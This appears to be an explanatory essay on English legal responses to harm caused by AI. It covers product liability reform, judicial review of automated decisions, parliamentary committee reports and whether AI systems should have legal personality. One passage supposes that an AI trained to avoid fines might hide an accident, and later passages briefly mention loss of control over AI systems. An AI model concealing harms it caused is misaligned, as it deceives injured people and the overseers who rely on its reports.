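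These groups may not want the same reform. Consumer groups have an interest in making claims easier, businesses want to know what they might have to pay, and insurers need rules clear enough to price the risk. When the Law Commission announced the review, it spoke of correcting, if necessary, the balance between protecting people from harm and supporting industry. Freshfields saw hints of a more pro-consumer approach. Their agreement is likely to be weakest on the presumption of defect, which would shift the burden of uncertainty from claimants to producers.

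Producers can object that they would have to pay for failures they could not have prevented, and that some would withdraw useful products or never release them. This is a reasonable worry for small firms and for developers who publish models that others then change. The objection is weaker for large companies that sell in the EU, because they will have to plan for stricter liability whatever Parliament does. The EU has revised its product liability directive to include software and to let courts presume a defect in some cases, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

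The strongest argument for reform is that producers know far more about their products than the people who use them. That was one reason for the 1987 Act, and it applies more strongly to AI because, as APIL pointed out, claimants may have no access to the software. Producers can also spread the cost of injuries across all their customers through prices.

### Decisions by public bodies

Product liability compensates people for damage, but people who receive an adverse decision from a public body usually want to know the reasons for it and to have the body decide again if it acted unlawfully. When there is no appeal, the usual way to challenge such a decision is judicial review. The court considers whether the public body applied the law correctly, considered the right things, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that a reasonable decision-maker could reach. It does not consider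 whether it would have made the same decision itself.

*AI and the Law* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical spousal visa application. An AI system concludes that a couple's relationship is not genuine, and the Home Office refuses the visa. The couple suspect that the system counted their age difference or the husband's nationality against them. If it did, the refusal may have been unlawful, but the couple have to show that it did, and even the officials may not know.

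Public bodies have a duty to be open with the court in judicial review, but the Home Office can only disclose reasons that it has. Having an official review the case might not solve the problem. If the official simply accepts the system's conclusion, the couple still have no real explanation. Considering the evidence afresh would give them one, but the system would then save much less work.

Existing law offers some protection here. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered a police force's use of live facial recognition. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal details of its training data. The court held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. That reasoning could help the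 couple if the Home Office had never tested its system properly, but they would still not learn why their own application failed.

The Commission included a project on public-sector automated decision-making in its Fourteenth Programme, published in September 2025. The discussion paper is unlikely to have prompted the project, because it came out only weeks before the programme. Inclusion in the programme comes well before any proposals. Product liability reached the proposal stage in October 2026.

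One reform could stop public bodies from using a system for important decisions unless they can give adequate reasons for each decision. That would protect people like the couple, but it might rule out systems that are more accurate than officials. A less restrictive rule could require testing and good records, which would make unlawful patterns easier to find across thousands of cases. It would be less useful to a person trying to understand a single refusal.

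### What the parliamentary committees recommended

Two committees have since called for legislation that goes well beyond product liability. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argued in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, that powerful AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

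This directly criticises the practice of firms dividing liability among themselves by contract, which the UKJT statement largely takes for granted. The criticism is persuasive where a small business has to accept a large developer's standard terms. It is less persuasive for a government department or a bank, which can negotiate and decides how to use the system. For example, a developer cannot easily prevent an employer from relying on a risk score to discipline staff.

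The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and the organisations that deploy their systems. These duties would apply before anyone was hurt, whereas product liability applies afterwards. They could also cover harms that the 1987 Act does not. For example, the committee heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect people from ethnic minorities. These prisoners may not have suffered any injury or property damage, so extending the Act to software would not help them.

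The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) is mainly about the safety of the most capable models. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, the ninth of which is inadequate liability and redress. Most of the others concern prevention, including the lack of any requirement to report incidents or any power to stop a model's deployment. The committee also suggests that developers may need a statutory duty to prevent harm.

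Some of these preventive measures could make liability more effective. For instance, if developers had to report incidents, a claimant might be able to show that a company already knew about a fault. But the committee also points out that firms in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. An English judgment is of little use to a claimant who cannot enforce it, which is a good reason for the Law Commission to look for liable parties within the UK.

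The Government had two months to respond to the human rights committee, so its reply was due in mid-November. A reply to the business committee would be due in January 2027 under the same convention. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, discussed AI safety with the business committee's chair on 30 November and called for "a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne asked about cyberattacks and the loss of control over AI systems, not about compensation.

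The Government made one narrower commitment in the October 2026 budget, to consult on liability for cyber breaches. These cases differ from the Law Commission's examples because a human attacker is usually to blame. The attacker is often impossible to find, however, so the practical question is whether a company with poor security should pay instead.

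## Whether AI systems should have legal personality

The Law Commission ends its discussion paper with the possibility of making AI systems themselves liable for harm they cause. Parliament would have to give some AI systems legal personality, so that people could sue them directly. The reforms discussed so far would instead make a human being or a company pay for the harm.

The Commission does not recommend granting AI systems legal personality. It calls the option "perhaps radical" and doubts that any current system is advanced enough to warrant it. But it expects the option to receive more attention as AI advances, and it thinks the discussion should start before highly advanced systems arrive. It thinks legal personality might be a "streamlined solution" to the immediate problem of liability but would raise many new problems.

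### A variable bundle of rights and duties

Different kinds of legal person have different rights and duties. An English company can own property, make contracts and commit crimes, but it cannot marry or vote. In *Bumper Development v Commissioner of Police* (1991), the Court of Appeal allowed a ruined Hindu temple, which was a legal person under Indian law, to sue in England for the return of a bronze statue. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Two people act for the river, one nominated by the Crown and the other by Māori tribes.

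A legal person need not be alive or able to think. The barrister Turner, who later helped write the UKJT statement, argues in *Robot Rules* (2019) that personality is a tool for furthering a society's aims, and that giving it to AI would not mean treating AI as human. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) accepts that most legal systems could create AI persons, but thinks the usual arguments fail to show that they should.

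Existing legal persons, such as companies, a temple and a river in New Zealand, offer limited guidance on AI. Human beings run the companies and speak for the temple and the river. An AI system would be given personality largely so that people could sue it, which was not New Zealand's reason for giving it to the river. The system would therefore need legal duties and money to pay damages.

### The arguments in favour

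The Commission's main argument for giving AI systems legal personality is that it could fill liability gaps. In the household robot example, the makers were careful, so the injured baby's family has no negligence claim against them. If the robot were a legal person, a court could ask whether the robot itself had taken enough care. It clearly had not, because it mistook the baby for rubbish, so the family would no longer need to show that a human was careless.

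Legal personality might also allow courts to hold companies vicariously liable for their AI agents, a possibility the Commission does not explore. If an AI system could itself commit a wrong, a court might treat a company's AI agent much like an employee and make the company pay the whole claim. Courts normally require a relationship similar to employment, so Parliament would need to say whether a company's relationship with its AI agent qualified.

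Chesterman thinks people often overstate the gaps, and would keep responsibility with users, owners and manufacturers. Strict liability for defective products could also help the baby's family without creating a new kind of legal person. This considerably weakens the case for personality.

The Commission also suggests that developers might innovate more if their systems' liabilities were separate from their own. An article published by the Future of Life Institute (2016) made this argument by analogy with companies, whose investors normally risk only the money they put in. But AI developers already operate through companies, and can limit their exposure by putting a risky product into a subsidiary. AI personality would give them more protection only if it blocked claims that people can now bring against them, in which case victims would fund the innovation by losing compensation.

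The third argument is that AI systems might develop more safely if they could be liable themselves. This depends on how developers train them. Chesterman points out that a fine would influence a system only if its programming made it pursue economic gain. Such a system might hide an accident if that cost less than preventing one. A developer who knows how to train a system to avoid fines could presumably train it to avoid the harm instead, which would not require legal personality.

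### An illustration: who pays a £2 million claim?

Suppose an AI system with legal personality has £50,000 and negligently injures someone, causing £2 million of harm. Assume that nobody else is liable, there are no other creditors and the case costs nothing to bring. These figures, and the guarantee and insurance limits below, are invented.

| Arrangement | Victim receives | Victim's loss |
|---|---:|---:|
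| Limited liability only | £50,000 | £1,950,000 |
| Owner's guarantee, capped at £500,000 | £550,000 | £1,450,000 |
| Unlimited guarantee from a solvent owner | £2,000,000 | None |
| Compulsory insurance, £1 million limit | £1,050,000 | £950,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, limit of £2 million or more | £2,000,000 | None |

With limited liability alone, the victim wins the case but recovers only 2.5% of the loss. This illustrates both of the Commission's objections to AI personality. Ensuring that AI systems held enough assets to pay claims would be complicated, and developers could use underfunded systems as "liability shields".

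Requiring each AI person to hold a minimum sum might not help much. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank notes that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). Their owners could then divide one business among many of them. An owner with £2 million could set up 40 AI persons with £50,000 each, and someone harmed by one of them could recover only £50,000.

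Courts sometimes look behind a company to the people who control it, and Chesterman suggests that similar rules could apply to AI. But English courts rarely do this. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the Supreme Court limited the power to cases where someone uses a company to evade or frustrate an existing obligation. An owner who sets up a poorly funded AI person before anyone is hurt would not yet have such an obligation to evade.

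If lawmakers create a legal person without settling who is liable for its debts, its creditors may have no one else to recover from when it runs out of money. The International Tin Council, which governments had set up to support the price of tin, collapsed in 1985 with large debts. In 1989 the House of Lords held that its creditors could not recover those debts from the member governments.

But legal personality need not protect developers from claims about their own carelessness. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal held a parent company liable in negligence to a subsidiary's employee who had been exposed to asbestos, while still treating the subsidiary as a separate legal person. If Parliament preserved claims like this, a victim could sue both the AI person and any careless developer. The "shield" objection is much stronger against a law that makes the AI person the only defendant.

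An unlimited guarantee from the owner ensures that the victim is compensated if the owner can pay, but it also removes most of the reason for making the AI system a legal person, because Parliament could make the owner liable instead.

Insurance is a more promising source of compensation. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, imagined a program that gradually took over a human trustee's work until someone setting up a trust decided to do without the human. One objection was that the program could not compensate the trust if it invested carelessly. Solum replied that the program could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could, but acknowledged that insurers might not cover intentional wrongdoing.

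Insurance for AI harm does not depend on legal personality either. A self-driving car is not a legal person, but under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 its insurer must compensate people injured while the car is driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was responsible. Chesterman similarly argues that a central compensation fund would resemble compulsory insurance and make personality "a mere formality".

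Zucca also identifies a risk to AI insurance generally. Insurers can usually rely on few of their customers having accidents at the same time. But if a thousand AI persons run on the same model, one defect could lead to a thousand claims, or £2 billion at £2 million each. Zucca argues that the developer's incentive to prevent harm then matters most, but that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the cost of its model's defects.

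### Designing an AI person

Parliament would first have to decide which systems qualified. The Commission says personality would seem inappropriate for a spam filter but is less sure about AI agents. It mentions that theorists have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as a threshold.

Autonomy is the easiest of these to observe, but it varies by degree. Using it as the test could also reward developers for removing human oversight, if legal personality reduced their liability.

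Awareness and intentionality are much harder to establish. In philosophy, intentionality means that thoughts are about something, and Solum discusses an argument about it by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese could follow a rulebook and write convincing answers in Chinese without understanding them. Searle concluded that a computer program's convincing answers do not prove that it understands them. Many people reject the argument, and a court could hardly be expected to settle the dispute in an injury claim.

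An AI system may not need awareness to be given legal personality. Chesterman distinguishes between giving AI personality because it would be useful and giving it because the system deserves it. Awareness matters little if the aim is to compensate accident victims, since companies have legal personality without it. It would matter a great deal if someone claimed that an AI system had interests of its own that the law should protect. Chesterman also warns that people readily attribute human qualities to a machine with a name or a humanlike appearance, which is a poor basis for either decision.

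The law would also have to specify what counts as the legal person. A business may run thousands of copies of one model and replace the model several times a year. The legal person could be the model, each running copy or the service that customers use, and a claimant would need to know which one to sue and whether it still existed after the last update.

Turner lists registration among the helpful features of a system of AI personality, along with the ability to hold assets. The Commission notes that an English company must register with the state, name its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file annual accounts. It expects AI persons with owners to need something similar. It also considers AI persons that nobody owns, which would still need identification. They would depart much further from existing law, because every English company must have at least one human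 director.

The Commission says there would have to be some way to punish an AI person for a crime. Chesterman suggests a court could fine it, seize its property, suspend its licence to operate or even order its destruction. But the state can already recall a dangerous product or revoke a licence without a criminal conviction, and fines deter companies largely because human managers want to avoid them.

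In the example of false statements to investors, a conviction would also require a court to find that the AI system had the necessary mental element. Even if the court did so and fined the system its entire £50,000, the company that used it could keep the profits from the sales unless the law also made the company pay. A conviction would express public disapproval, which Chesterman accepts may be better than leaving a crime unpunished, but it might have little effect on the people who could prevent another crime.

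Applying negligence law to AI systems would require a standard of care for them. The Commission asks whether a court should compare an AI system with a reasonable human professional, since the system may be better at some tasks and worse at others. According to the Commission, AI working alone diagnosed 92% of cases accurately in a study of chest X-rays, compared with 74% for radiologists working alone. Judging such a system by the human standard might excuse mistakes that a comparable system would have avoided. Under a higher standard, a hospital's AI system could be liable for missing a tumour when a human radiologist would not be.

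### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

In a non-binding 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine several ways to deal with liability, including a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

In 2018, experts in AI, law and other fields replied with an open letter. It had more than 150 signatories according to Ryan Abbott, quoted by Heller, and 285 by July 2025 according to the Law Commission. The signatories argued that legal personality for robots would be ethically and legally inappropriate, whichever existing model lawmakers followed. In their view, treating robots like natural persons would give them human rights, while the company and trust models both assume that humans are ultimately in charge.

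The letter is persuasive about robots that nobody controls, but less so about an AI person with a human owner and a narrow set of duties. Chesterman observes that even a status modelled on natural persons would not necessarily include every human right. Nevertheless, the Law Commission reports that the EU has not taken the idea further. In April 2020, a draft report on intellectual property for the European Parliament opposed giving AI any kind of personality.

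### Reactions to the Law Commission's paper

The paper discusses legal personality in a little over two of its 23 pages, but much of the legal press led with it. Artificial Lawyer published *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025) on the day the paper came out. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) and Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* also focused on it in their headlines. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that the Commission had "floated the idea" but had proposed no reforms. MLex and Airmic (2025), an association of risk managers, gave more weight to the paper's other subjects.

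The headlines were accurate about the most novel idea in the paper but could mislead readers about the Commission's priorities. Whittaker, a practitioner, also used the question as a title, in *Should AI be given legal personality?*, but explained that the discussion paper's purpose was to encourage discussion. Later legal work in England has concentrated on existing legal persons. The UKJT statement assumes that AI has no legal personality, and the Commission's product liability proposals would extend the liability of producers and other businesses.

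Some American legislators want to rule out legal personality for AI. Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic member of Kentucky's House of Representatives, proposed legislation in September 2026 to confirm that AI cannot be a person. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) reports that Camuel wants to stop people from escaping criminal responsibility by using AI to commit a crime. That would not close the liability gap in the Law Commission's investor example, where no human had a guilty state of mind.

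A New Jersey bill goes further towards compensation. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, explains that it would classify chatbots as consumer products and could make their providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. The bill, which is based on model legislation that treats chatbots as products rather than people, was still in committee in mid-November 2026.

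Some academics have also continued to oppose legal personality for AI. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that personhood for the most advanced AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They think current systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack the kind of consciousness personhood requires, partly because these systems increasingly operate as swarms. The paper also discusses the risk of losing control of AI systems that operate as "machine corporations", and recommends control by natural persons, among other measures. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which ten years earlier published the argument that AI personality might one day help innovation.
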